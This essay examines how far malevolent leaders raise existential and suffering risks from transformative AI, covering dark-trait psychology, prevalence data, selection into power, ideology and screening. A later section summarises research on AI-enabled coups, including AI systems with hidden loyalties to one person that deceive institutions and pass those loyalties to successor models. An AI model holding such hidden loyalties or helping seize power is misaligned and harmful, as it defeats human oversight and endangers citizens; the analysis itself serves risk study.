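# How much malevolent actors raise existential and suffering risks from transformative AI

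## What do Althaus and Baumann claim?

Risks from malevolent actors are the dangers that arise when cruel, callous or ruthlessly self-serving people hold great power. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, published in April 2020, Althaus and Baumann examine what such people could do to humanity's whole future, especially with advanced artificial intelligence. They argue that malevolent people in power make both existential catastrophe and astronomical suffering more likely.

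The post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. David Althaus belonged to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works mainly to prevent extreme future suffering and that funded Althaus's work on the post. Tobias Baumann co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, which has a similar aim. Althaus and Baumann took suffering as seriously as extinction and wrote mainly for longtermists, who believe that how present actions affect the far future matters a great deal morally.

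### The vocabulary

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's potential value. A pandemic that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a permanent worldwide tyranny, even if billions of people lived under it.

An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. One example would be a civilisation spread over many planets whose rulers keep vast numbers of beings in torment. An s-risk is called agential if an agent causes the suffering on purpose, whether from cruelty, as punishment or to carry out a threat. Existential risks and s-risks partly overlap. A permanent torture state would be both, but human extinction would be only an existential risk, because it would end human suffering.

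A risk factor makes catastrophes more likely or worse without being a separate catastrophe. High blood pressure is a risk factor for strokes, and mistrust between great powers is a risk factor for nuclear war.

The post doesn't define transformative AI, but the term usually means AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by taking over most scientific and economic work. Lock-in is a state in which nobody can displace a set of values or rulers any longer. Althaus and Baumann illustrate it by imagining Hitler or Stalin with two technologies. One is an AI that is as versatile as a human being and does what its master wants (intent-aligned AI), and the other is a way of copying a mind into a computer so that its owner need never die. Khrushchev, who took over after Stalin died, did far less harm with much the same ideology, but an immortal Stalin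 would have had no successor.

### What malevolence means

In their 2020 post, Althaus and Baumann start from Hitler, Mao and Stalin, look for traits these men seem to have shared, and call people malevolent if at least some of those traits are highly elevated in them. The post has no one-sentence definition of malevolence, but a sequel does. *What is malevolence?* (Althaus, Nguyen and Harris, 2024) describes it as a tendency to disvalue, or fail to value, the well-being of others. "Malevolent actor" is then shorthand for someone with strongly elevated malevolent traits, and so a higher chance of doing serious harm.

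For the traits themselves Althaus and Baumann turn to the dark tetrad, a group of four that personality psychologists have studied extensively:

- Machiavellianism is the disposition to manipulate and deceive others for one's own ends, with indifference to morality and an obsession with power or wealth.
- Narcissism joins an inflated sense of one's importance to a craving for admiration and a lack of empathy. The personality cults of twentieth-century dictators are the post's main exhibit.
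- Psychopathy is a mixture of boldness, callousness, impulsiveness, missing guilt and antisocial behaviour.
- Sadism is pleasure in inflicting suffering on others.

How much each trait matters depends on the kind of catastrophe. A Machiavellian harms people who stand in the way and may lose interest in them afterwards, while a sadist has a reason to harm people even when they pose no obstacle. This makes sadism especially relevant to agential s-risks. Althaus, Nguyen and Harris add vengefulness and spite to the worrying traits. They also discuss retributivism, the view that making wrongdoers suffer is good in itself, which a person can hold on principle without taking pleasure in the suffering.

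The four traits overlap heavily. People who score high on narcissism also tend to score above average on sadism, and below average on altruism, humility and honesty. In 2018 the psychologists Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed that the overlap reflects a common core, which they called the dark factor, or D. They were following Charles Spearman, who had shown about a century earlier that people who do well on one type of intelligence test typically do well on the others, and had explained this by a general factor, now known as g. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'*, they surveyed more than 2,500 people from German online panels about nine traits, including egoism, spitefulness, narcissism and sadism. Some of the surveys also recorded questionable conduct, such as cheating in a test. The traits shared a readiness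 to put one's own advantage first while ignoring, accepting or deliberately causing harm to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so. The justifying beliefs are especially strong in narcissism, while sadism is marked more by deliberate harm.

A general factor summarises correlations, which may have other explanations. *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality* notes that some psychologists think low scores on honesty and humility, or on agreeableness, explain the common core better than a separate dark factor does. This dispute matters little to the 2020 argument, which needs only that the dangerous traits cluster in the same people. A more serious worry is the loss of detail. Althaus, Nguyen and Harris concede that D does not fully capture any single dark trait, so two people with the same score may differ in whether they enjoy cruelty, the trait that matters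 most for s-risks.

Althaus and Baumann treat malevolence as a continuum, like extraversion or intelligence. Many people flatter their superiors and enjoy the minor mishaps of a politician they dislike, but very few would enjoy watching torture or kill old friends to secure their own position. Labels such as "psychopath" divide this continuum at a more or less arbitrary point. They can also mislead people who think of malevolence as all or nothing, who may conclude that someone who makes real sacrifices for a cause cannot be very malevolent. Althaus, Nguyen and Harris offer Stalin as a counterexample, because he probably had elevated dark traits yet repeatedly risked imprisonment and death for communism.

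The standard clinical checklist for psychopathy has twenty items in two groups. One group covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt; the other covers impulsiveness, angry reactions and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann argue that someone high on the cruel and manipulative items but low on the impulsive ones is probably more dangerous than someone high on both, because impulsive offenders get caught. Psychiatrists and courts are less likely to meet a malevolent person with self-control, charm and intelligence, who doesn't need a therapist, avoids conviction and understands the value of seeming kind. *On the (number of) aversive traits* similarly separates two parts of psychopathy, meanness, which is harmful to others in itself, and disinhibition, which is mainly a failure of planning and restraint. Diao (2024) argues in *Reimagining malevolence* that very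 violent people may matter little in the long run, because others tend to imprison or kill them.

Meanness and poor self-control tend to go together, which is somewhat reassuring because poor self-control makes it harder to win power and keep it. But it also means that studies of prisoners, on which much of the research on psychopathy rests, are least informative about the people the argument concerns, who are callous but have enough self-control to win power.

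### The chain of the argument

Althaus and Baumann's argument starts from the claim that malevolent people often gain power, without which they could hardly affect the long-term future. They point to a long list of dictators as the most visible cases, and to some evidence that malevolent people are over-represented among business, military and political leaders. One reason is that narcissism and Machiavellianism often bring an obsession with power and fame. Another may be that people who shrink from betrayal and murder are at a disadvantage when competing for power in a revolution or in a state without the rule of law.

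The argument also requires that a leader's character affects what they do. This is harder to establish, because the conditions that let tyrants rise also produce atrocities in other ways. Althaus and Baumann grant that political instability and fanatical ideology matter, and even that ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger impact on history than individual personalities. They reply that an ideology leaves its leaders room for interpretation, and that malevolent people are more likely to adopt a violent one. They add that tens of millions of people already work against extremism and for stable government, while hardly anyone works on malevolence. This last point is about where extra effort would do the most good, and it leaves open how much of the harm comes from character.

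The harm must also last to matter much from a longtermist point of view. Althaus and Baumann openly speculate that without Stalin and Mao, a communist China would have been less likely, relations with the United States might be better, and the danger of an AI arms race might be lower. They also note that the Second World War may have increased long-term stability by leading to the United Nations. They argue that advanced technology makes lasting harm more plausible, because it increases what one ruler can do and could make the result permanent by eliminating rivals and keeping the ruler alive, so that no successor takes over.

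If all this holds, keeping malevolent people from power would lower many risks at once, which would be good on most moral views. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Risks from malevolent actors* therefore classes malevolence as a risk factor rather than a distinct kind of risk. Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent leaders to spread extremism, to make great-power war, arms races and a global totalitarian regime more likely, and to act recklessly in moments like the Cuban Missile Crisis. They also expect such leaders to weaken institutions through corruption, censorship, inequality and loss of trust. Their AI scenarios are more direct. A reckless developer could ignore warning signs and build a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. A leader more willing to threaten than to bargain could let a conflict escalate. A sadist could gain the means to create unprecedented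 suffering, or a small group could take permanent control of the Earth.

These predictions are in tension with the picture of a controlled, strategic malevolent actor. The prediction of recklessness rests largely on the link between psychopathy and extreme risk-taking. A patient, strategic leader may be no more careless than other leaders with AI that could kill everyone, including them. Such a person might still take a calculated gamble for a large enough prize, but careless AI development seems most plausible from impulsive actors, and a lasting dictatorship from controlled ones.

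### Caveats and the missing number

Althaus and Baumann call the evidence that links malevolent leaders to the broad risk factors "fairly weak" and say they are only somewhat confident in it. For example, to support the claim that malevolent leaders reduce trust in government, they cite a finding that political scandals lower trust, then add, without data, that malevolent leaders plausibly cause more scandals. Bad institutions may also worsen people's character. The University of Copenhagen's *“Dark” personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality* (2025) reports that researchers studied nearly two million people in 183 countries and found a moderate link between D and the corruption, inequality, poverty and violence of a society some twenty years earlier.

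Hindsight is another difficulty, which Althaus and Baumann acknowledge. Biographers may look for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook the same signs in leaders who did good. The apparent match between a ruler's malevolence and the number of deaths would then come partly from how people write history.

They also attribute many of the world's biggest problems mostly to incompetence, irrationality, indifference and failures to coordinate, rather than to malevolence. Indifference doesn't fit well in that list, because the 2024 definition counts a failure to value the well-being of others as a form of malevolence, though often a mild one. Any estimate depends on the definition, because malevolent actors are rarer and much worse under a narrow definition than under a broad one, which includes many people who are not very different from everybody else.

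The post proposes remedies ranging from political reform to personality tests that a clever liar could not game, but gives no figure for how much malevolent people add to existential risk or s-risk. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with social impact, also says in its short profile *Risks from malevolent actors* that it is unclear how large the problem is compared with others.

An estimate needs a value for each link in the chain. For the case in which someone gains decisive control over transformative AI, one can write the added risk as

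*c × m × (h₁ − h₂)*

where *c* is the chance that one person or a small group gains such control, *m* is the chance that whoever gains it is strongly malevolent, *h₁* is the chance of catastrophe under a malevolent controller, and *h₂* is the chance under the person who would otherwise have been in charge. Suppose, purely to show the arithmetic, that *c* is 10 per cent, *m* is 20 per cent, *h₁* is 50 per cent and *h₂* is 20 per cent. Malevolence then adds 0.6 percentage points to the total risk.

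The value of *m* has to describe the people who win such a contest, who may be far from typical of the population. Because of the subtraction, the added risk is close to zero if an ordinary ruler with absolute power would do nearly as badly as a malevolent one, however many malevolent people there are at the top. S-risks need their own calculation, because *h₂* may be tiny for deliberate mass cruelty and substantial for extinction by accident. The added risk does not include the harm that malevolent leaders do through war, extremism and decaying institutions without ever controlling an advanced AI.

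## Do malevolent people reach power, and does their character change what they do?

The chance that a strongly malevolent person will control transformative AI depends on how common such people are and how likely they are to gain power compared with other people. Psychologists know more about how common they are, but estimates vary widely depending on whom researchers test and what cutoff they use.

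### How common are the traits?

*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 16 samples totalling 11,497 adults from North America, Europe and Australia. It estimated the prevalence of psychopathy at 4.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 7.9 per cent), with individual samples ranging from 0 to 21 per cent. Seven of the samples consisted of university students, whose pooled rate was 8.1 per cent, compared with 1.9 per cent for adults in the wider community. The 4.5 per cent estimate may therefore be too high for the general population.

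The estimated rate also depends on the instrument. Studies that used the standard clinical checklist or its short version gave a pooled rate of only 1.2 per cent. Psychologists developed that checklist by studying prisoners, and it gives points for juvenile delinquency, revoked parole and a varied criminal career. A ruthless executive with a clean record can't earn those points, so Althaus, Nguyen and Harris consider 4.5 per cent the more relevant figure for long-term risk.

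The questionnaires behind the higher rates have a different weakness. Some researchers classify people as psychopathic if they score more than two standard deviations above a reference group's average. If scores follow a bell curve, that rule picks out about 2.3 per cent of the reference group, however kind or cruel its members are. Researchers can use such rates to show that one group scores higher than another, but not to work out how many dangerous people either group contains.

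The review's estimate of 12.9 per cent for people in certain organisations rests on three samples totalling 668 people: American managers and executives, Australian purchasing professionals, and the staff of an Australian advertising agency, nearly half of whom held low-level jobs. The confidence interval runs from 3.2 to 24.7 per cent. This is weak evidence about people with real power, and Sanz-García and colleagues advise caution.

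Estimates of the prevalence of narcissism are just as sensitive to the cut-off. Althaus, Nguyen and Harris compare two readings of one survey of 43,093 American adults. Trull and colleagues (2010) found narcissistic personality disorder in 6.2 per cent when they required at least five of nine symptoms, with at least one causing some social or occupational trouble. The rate falls to 1.0 per cent if every symptom counted has to cause distress or impairment. The stricter rule may exclude people who matter for long-term risk, since narcissists whose grandiosity causes them no trouble are better placed to win power.

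Most data on the wish to hurt people come from dark-factor questionnaires. In a public dataset of more than 37,000 people from over thirty countries, about 17 per cent agreed or strongly agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21 per cent said they would take a punch if it meant someone they disliked would receive two. Nearly 12 per cent disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable.

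These answers are alarming, but some people who agreed with the statement about hell may have been thinking of one particular abuser, and others may not have taken it literally. Althaus, Nguyen and Harris allow that perhaps 4 per cent of respondents answered insincerely, but they still expect self-reports to understate dark traits overall, because people hide such traits from others and sometimes from themselves. That is plausible for a job interview, but people have less reason to lie on an anonymous questionnaire, and also less reason to answer it carefully.

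Althaus, Nguyen and Harris also estimate that about 3 per cent of people who took the survey on the dark-factor researchers' website gave answers that would be concerning in someone with influence over transformative AI. A person who agreed with every dark statement and disagreed with every kind one would score at roughly that level. The estimate is reasonable only as a starting point for a calculation, because it depends on Althaus, Nguyen and Harris's judgement of what is concerning, and because people who choose to take a test of their own dark side may score higher or lower than the public would.

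### Who gets to the top?

People with stronger dark traits tend to want power more, but many people who want power never get it. The best direct evidence on politicians comes from Germany. *Who Are the “Dark” Politicians?* (Maier, Dian and Oschatz, 2022) reports a survey of candidates after six state elections in 2021 and 2022, with 1,632 usable replies. The candidates' average score for dark traits was 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than that of German students in earlier research. Althaus, Nguyen and Harris call this gap substantial.

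However, the two groups answered different questionnaires, with between 16 and 70 questions for the students and only six for the candidates. According to *Additional information on the development and the psychometric characteristics*, a supplement to the candidate study, the researchers left out questions too harsh for politicians, such as one about lying or cheating to get one's way. They kept a statement that many harmless people would agree with, that there are things one should hide to preserve one's reputation. The same person could easily score higher on the politicians' questionnaire than on the students', so the size of the gap means little.

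Comparisons among the candidates avoid this problem because all of them answered the same six questions. Those who won seats scored slightly lower on dark traits than those who lost, and the difference disappeared when Maier and colleagues controlled for general personality traits. Sitting members scored no higher than challengers, although they were less likely to reply. Dark traits may draw people into politics, but they don't seem to have helped candidates win seats in German state elections.

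Research on national leaders usually relies on experts' ratings because leaders rarely fill in questionnaires. Maier and colleagues cite work by Alessandro Nai (2022) in which 49 leading candidates from 22 countries averaged 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4. This corresponds to 3.6 on the German scale, far above the state candidates. But experts know these politicians mostly from their public conduct and may judge opponents more harshly than allies.

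The literature on business is larger and gives only modest support to the popular picture of the psychopathic boss. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) combined 92 samples and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective once they led. The higher likelihood of becoming a leader appeared among men and was largely absent among women. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms suggest that moderate psychopathic tendencies may suit leaders best, because boldness helps with difficult decisions while recklessness and nastiness produce fear. Companies may also fail to stop harmful managers, since victims often find another job instead of reporting abuse, according to Iowa State University's (2018) account of the research.

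Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities*, found that disagreeable people had no advantage in gaining power. They tested the personalities of American university students, then asked about their power at work about 14 years later, with 457 people in one study and 214 in another. Measuring personality first matters because power can make people more disagreeable. Extraverted students gained more power, but selfish, combative and manipulative students did not, even in workplaces with a combative culture. Disagreeable people benefited from intimidating others more, but they were also less generous and had poorer relationships, which roughly cancelled out the benefit. *Predicting Leader Emergence with Bright and Dark Traits* (2019) likewise reports that leaders were more agreeable and less Machiavellian than non-leaders, though neither trait predicted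 leadership once the analysis accounted for the overlap between traits.

In the larger study by Anderson and colleagues, the confidence interval for the effect of disagreeableness ran from −0.04 to 0.14, which is consistent with the weak advantage that Landay and colleagues found. Even a weak correlation can matter among the most powerful people. Suppose that a dark trait and power both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.1. The 3 per cent of people with the highest trait scores would then make up about 5 per cent of the most powerful 1 per cent, and about 8 per cent of the most powerful one in a million. This assumes that the relationship stays the same at the highest levels of power, which studies of ordinary managers can't establish.

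Such studies also can't settle what happens in a revolution, civil war or dictatorship, where a trait that gives a negligible advantage in American firms could give a large one. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings don't directly address electoral politics, but that disagreeable politicians might also struggle to keep the alliances they need. A ruler who can have rivals killed, however, needs less goodwill. Althaus, Nguyen and Harris cite the political scientist Jeff Colgan, who argues that revolutionary politics favours ambitious, ruthless and risk-tolerant people. They add that some environments may select for malevolence so strongly that its prevalence in the population hardly matters.

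The effect of selection is easiest to see with assumed numbers. Say that 3 per cent of people have concerning traits and that they are three times as likely as others to reach power. Their share of the powerful is then

*(3 × 0.03) / (3 × 0.03 + 0.97) ≈ 0.085*

or about 8.5 per cent. Among ten people who reach power independently, the chance that at least one has concerning traits rises from 26 per cent without selection to 59 per cent with it. If such people are only one and a half times as likely to reach power, the share is 4.4 per cent and the chance is 36 per cent. Repeated selection adds up quickly: if a further contest among the powerful, this time for control of AI, again favoured them threefold, they would make up about 22 per cent of the winners.

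People don't rise to power independently of each other. Leaders promote people who resemble them or whom they can control, so malevolent people may cluster in some governments and be rare in others. The risk also depends on how a group makes decisions. Under the threefold assumption, the chance that six or more of the ten have concerning traits is below one in ten thousand, so a group of ten that decides by majority is much safer than ten people who can each do great damage alone.

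### Does it matter who rules?

Ordinary changes of leader are weak evidence of a ruler's influence, because countries often replace their leaders when things are already going badly. To avoid this problem, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, compared economic growth before and after the deaths of 57 national leaders in office, all from natural causes or accidents after the Second World War. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy, so if leaders made no difference, growth should have shifted no more around these deaths than at other times.

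Growth did shift more. The effect was strongest in autocracies, especially where few institutions constrained the ruler, and Jones and Olken found no clear effect in democracies. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation change in leader quality alters annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points.

This is good evidence that an unconstrained ruler personally affects a country. But a leader can affect growth through competence or economic beliefs rather than malevolence, and a cruel ruler may manage an economy well. For mass killing, we have to rely on historical cases, where hindsight can bias how we judge a leader's character. Testimony from before the killing helps reduce that bias. In January 1923, more than a decade before the Great Terror, Lenin dictated a note calling Stalin too rude and proposing his removal as general secretary. But Lenin had quarrelled with Stalin by then, and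 a fair test would also need early testimony about rude and ambitious politicians who never killed anyone.

Another objection is that power makes rulers cruel, whatever they were like before. Some experiments suggest instead that power brings out existing differences. *Cheating at the Top*, a study of power and dishonesty, cites research in which students who wanted a fair return for what they gave used power selfishly, while students who were willing to benefit others did not. Its own main finding is that a dominant personality explains dishonesty more consistently than social power does. But dictators have far more power than participants in an experiment, and decades without criticism or punishment may change people in ways that no experiment can reproduce.

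If power corrupts most people, malevolence would be more common among rulers than surveys of the public suggest. But the people who would rule in place of malevolent candidates would also become more dangerous, so screening candidates for dark traits would achieve less, and limits on power would matter more.

Unstable regimes raise a similar difficulty. The chaos that helps tyrants take power also kills people in other ways, so the correlation between brutal rulers and high death tolls overstates the rulers' effect. But some of the deaths chaos causes are still due to the ruler's character if it brings a ruthless leader to power where a milder one would have killed fewer people. Measuring that effect requires comparing different rulers of the same country in similar conditions, and there are few such cases.

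Colonialism is the standard example for the view that incentives outweigh character. It lasted for centuries, enriched the colonising countries and involved vast numbers of people who were probably no crueller than average. One reply is that rulers differed. Leopold II of Belgium governed the Congo Free State as a personal possession, and soldiers enforced rubber quotas by torturing workers and cutting off their hands. Estimates of deaths range from 1.5 to 15 million, and outrage abroad helped force Leopold to hand the territory to the Belgian state. Yet in neighbouring territory, which he did not rule, French concession companies also used forced labour to collect rubber, with heavy loss of life. The profits probably explain why such systems arose in several places, while the character of those in charge affected how far they went and how soon they stopped.

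### Ideology as the rival explanation

Ideology is a stronger rival explanation, because it can account for why people kill without any prospect of profit. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the EA Forum, defines fanaticism as the combination of absolute certainty, dividing humanity into good and evil, and being ready to use any means. It calls fanaticism a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800 and attributes 69 per cent of deaths from mass violence to fanatical actors.

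The essay's percentages imply a total of about 253 million deaths, but its text also gives a total of 266 million. About 175 million deaths would be 69 per cent of the smaller total and 66 per cent of the larger, so the discrepancy makes little difference to the argument.

How scholars decide who counts as a fanatic matters more. In Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, between 500,000 and a million people died in anti-communist massacres that the United States encouraged and supported. Critics of the essay cited the massacres as a crime of a liberal power that saw itself as rational. One author replied that fanatical anti-communism had largely driven them. The reply is defensible, since many of those involved did see an existential struggle that justified any means. But if scholars identify fanaticism mainly by the atrocities committed in its name, the link between fanaticism and atrocity becomes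 partly true by definition, and judgements about malevolent dictators have the same weakness.

The shares of deaths attributed to fanaticism and malevolence can add up to more than 100 per cent. If an atrocity needed both a fanatical movement and a malevolent leader, removing either would have prevented it, so each is responsible for all the deaths. The essay's 69 per cent share for fanaticism is therefore compatible with malevolence playing a very large part or a very small one.

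Some evidence links dark personality traits to extreme views in ordinary politics. In the German survey, candidates with more extreme views reported slightly darker personalities, although the predicted difference between a moderate and an extreme candidate was less than a fifth of a point. Althaus, Nguyen and Harris suggest that Stalin may have been drawn to communism partly because it allowed violent tactics. Ideology also gives malevolent leaders followers who will kill for a cause but would never kill for the leader's private benefit.

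Hitler, Stalin and Mao each combined a violent ideology with what looks like a malevolent character, so comparing them does little to separate the effects of the two. In Hitler's case, separating them may be impossible. He wrote much of the doctrine himself, and his hatred of Jews was both a personal passion and the centre of the ideology. His regime also fell with him, so no successor ruled Germany with the same beliefs and a different temperament.

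Stalin's case provides more evidence. He had many old Bolsheviks shot who had devoted their lives to the same cause, and a sincere communist without his suspicion and vindictiveness might have spared them. But Lenin had already used terror to further the revolution, and the party had taught its members to see whole classes as enemies. Khrushchev's milder rule suggests that Stalin's character mattered, but Khrushchev and the other survivors had lived in fear of the terror, which gave them good reason to end it whatever their characters.

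Mao's Great Leap Forward, the campaign for rapid collectivisation and industrial growth that began in 1958, grew out of beliefs that many in the party shared, so ideology explains it much better than malevolence does. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in 1959, Mao had him dismissed and continued it, and the famine it caused went on to kill tens of millions of people. His response to Peng looks more like a matter of character, though a fanatic with no cruelty might also have taken the criticism for treason.

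## Does AI make power easier to seize, and what would keep it from malevolent people?

Mao could not have dismissed Peng Dehuai or taken grain from starving villages by himself. Other party leaders had to accept the dismissal, and a vast number of local officials had to collect the grain. Every ruler so far has relied on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but the forces they counted on never stormed the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

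This check often fails. Stalin and Mao found enough willing people for as long as they lived, and according to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, internal protest has not overthrown any of history's most totalitarian regimes. The need for supporters is a bigger obstacle to people still trying to take power. A soldier who joins a coup risks execution if the rest of the army stays loyal, so plotters have to persuade many people at once that the coup will succeed.

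### Power without followers

In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group seizes power using advanced AI in place of human supporters. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. Machines that replaced those soldiers would have whatever loyalties their developers had given them, on purpose or by accident. The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in strategy, hacking and weapons design and can also control robots, which was far beyond the systems of April 2025.

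The most visible danger is an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader. Forethought doesn't expect this by default, because courts, legislators and the public will press for systems that follow the law. But a head of state who is commander-in-chief can reasonably cite that role to demand obedience from military AI. Developers also have to decide what a system should do when a president and a court disagree about what is legal. In a war or other emergency, an army might deploy the system before they have decided.

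An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while serving one person. Forethought thinks senior executives of AI companies are the people most likely to create one. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and end up in the AI systems of an army that never dealt with the executive. In 2025, Forethought judged that such deception was still basic and easy to discover. Detection methods will improve too, so the danger is greatest where one developer is far ahead of everyone who could inspect its work.

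Exclusive access to powerful AI could be enough to seize power, even if no army or ministry had automated its work. People could keep each other in check if they all had equally good strategic advice and defences against hacking. But few organisations can afford to build the most advanced systems, and a developer that uses AI to speed up its research might leave its rivals behind. Access could also narrow inside the company, as AI replaces the researchers who now need to use the best models. A few executives or officials would then have the equivalent of an enormous expert staff, without employees who might leak their plan. They might not need much force, since a few battalions have sometimes carried out a successful coup while the rest of the army stood aside.

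*Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), published by 80,000 Hours, gives three main reasons why AI might not enable a power grab: AI may never become powerful enough, those who fall behind may catch up, and people who hold power now will fight to keep it. Fear that the AI would turn on them may also deter would-be plotters. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus see a 74 per cent chance that transformative AI will be in several hands rather than one.

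Rivalry between developers protects people less than this figure suggests. A Chinese competitor does nothing to stop an American president from using AI against Congress, because a coup requires superiority only over one country's institutions. Fast diffusion helps more, since it gives those institutions the same tools, but a lag of a few months could matter a great deal if AI were speeding up its own development. Wide access also brings dangers, such as help with biological weapons. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats neither concentrated nor widespread access as automatically safe, and points out that concentration alone is not a catastrophe. Someone who predicts a catastrophe also has to explain why the powerful would do harm and why nobody could correct them.

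### Does AI favour malevolent people in particular?

Malevolence is one reason powerful people might do harm, but the three dangers that Forethought describes would exist even if every general and chief executive were of average character. These dangers raise *c*, the chance that one person or a small group gains control of transformative AI. It is a separate question whether AI also raises *m*, the chance that whoever gains control is strongly malevolent.

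*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* concludes that fanatics and malevolent actors may be only somewhat likelier than others to attempt a coup, but that the difference in outcome is far larger, with perhaps orders of magnitude more suffering under them. Most fanatics who gained power did so through violent coups or revolutions, as Lenin and Mao did, and both fanatics and malevolent people have fewer scruples about violence than others. A very kind person would hardly want to stage a coup and would probably be bad at it. But ordinary ambition or a sincere belief that the country needs rescuing can also motivate one. If AI made it possible to take power by manipulation, with little bloodshed, people who would never order soldiers to shoot might be tempted too. Both conclusions are judgements, and no dataset of attempted coups supports the one about likelihood.

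AI would also change which traits help someone seize power. In the study by Anderson and colleagues, disagreeable people gained power by intimidating others but lost it through bad relationships. A leader's cruelty would not make an AI workforce resign or conspire, so someone too unpleasant to hold a human coalition together could still command AIs. This would favour malevolent people, but fanatics would lose one of their main advantages, a mass of followers ready to die for the cause.

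The people best placed to attempt an AI-enabled coup would already be running an AI company, an army or a government. So *m* depends heavily on who holds those jobs when the technology arrives, and on the ordinary promotions and elections that put them there. The contest for AI itself might add less selection for malevolence than a civil war does.

80,000 Hours thinks people willing to seize power will quite likely have other bad traits, but says someone might seize it reluctantly, to stop a race to build unsafe AI. It also describes ways power could become concentrated without a coup. A company might become richer than the rest of the world combined, or a government funded by taxes on AI companies might lose its financial reason to care about voters. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines a future in which elections continue and people grow rich, but a handful of oligarchs decide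 foreign policy and investment. These routes probably select less strongly for ruthlessness than a coup does, because nobody has to decide to overthrow a government.

### The debate of 2026

The most prominent warnings of 2026 are mainly about concentrated power, whoever holds it. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that today's autocracies can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders allow, and that autonomous drones and AI surveillance would remove that limit. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed in order by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large datacentres, and AI companies, including Anthropic. The ranking reflects access to AI, political power and records of repression, not the personalities of individual leaders.

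Later in the year, Amodei warned in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that rapid progress could allow a surprise seizure of power. A drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse. He therefore wants autonomous weapons and the systems that direct them to be subject to courts, legislation and senior human overseers.

Anthropic tries to train its Claude models to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic itself. In the constitution that it published in January 2026 and uses for this training, the company asks Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that seizures of power have always needed. Legitimacy depends on whether people gain power by a fair process, remain accountable to courts, elections and a free press, and act openly. These tests apply whether or not the person seeking power is malevolent. The weakness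 of this approach is that the company could train a later model to comply.

Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over who should set such limits. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web (2026) in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and in September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's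 speech.

Each side had reason to fear the other. A government that can use AI without restriction might turn it on its own citizens, and a private company that can change how an army's systems behave has a power that no voter gave it. Both fears apply even if no one is malevolent. There are also doubts about how much Anthropic's limits achieve. In January 2026 The Decoder reported that partners such as the data company Palantir were already running Claude in classified networks, and that US immigration officers were using Palantir to track down migrants. It warned that Amodei's products could strengthen autocracy at home while he tried to defend democracy against foreign autocrats.

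Forethought and 80,000 Hours also focus on power itself. 80,000 Hours argues that concentrated power could end in tyranny partly because rulers may be malevolent or extremely selfish, and partly because power corrupts. Of the recent contributions, the essay on fanaticism gives the most weight to character, but it too recommends preventing coups no matter who attempts them.

### Screening people

In 2020, Althaus and Baumann put much of their hope in tests of malevolence that people could not manipulate. Employers, parties or voters would use them to keep dangerous people out of the most powerful positions.

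Ordinary questionnaires can't screen out malevolent people because they ask whether someone enjoys hurting others or would lie to get ahead, and anyone clever enough to be dangerous knows which answers to give. Personality tests that measure performance instead of asking people about themselves would be harder to fake, but Althaus and Baumann found few of them, and those seemed to have low validity.

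Reports from colleagues are better evidence because the candidate doesn't write them. Former subordinates are especially useful, since people who flatter their superiors may behave differently towards those who can't harm them. But a charming manipulator may have fooled colleagues for years, or may bribe or frighten them into silence. Background checks rely less on anyone's opinion. For top-secret clearances, American investigators already interview former spouses, friends and neighbours and review medical records, an intrusion that most people would reject for a routine job. But background checks can miss someone who has behaved well while waiting for a chance to do harm.

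Brain scans might one day detect pleasure at another person's pain, but researchers would have to develop such a test mostly on diagnosed psychopaths, so it would have the same problem as studies of prisoners.

Even a good test wrongly flags many people when the trait is rare. Suppose 5 per cent of 1,000 candidates are strongly malevolent, and a test flags 90 per cent of them (its sensitivity) and clears 90 per cent of the others (its specificity). It flags 45 of the 50 malevolent candidates but also 95 of the 950 others, so only about 32 per cent of the 140 people it flags are malevolent.

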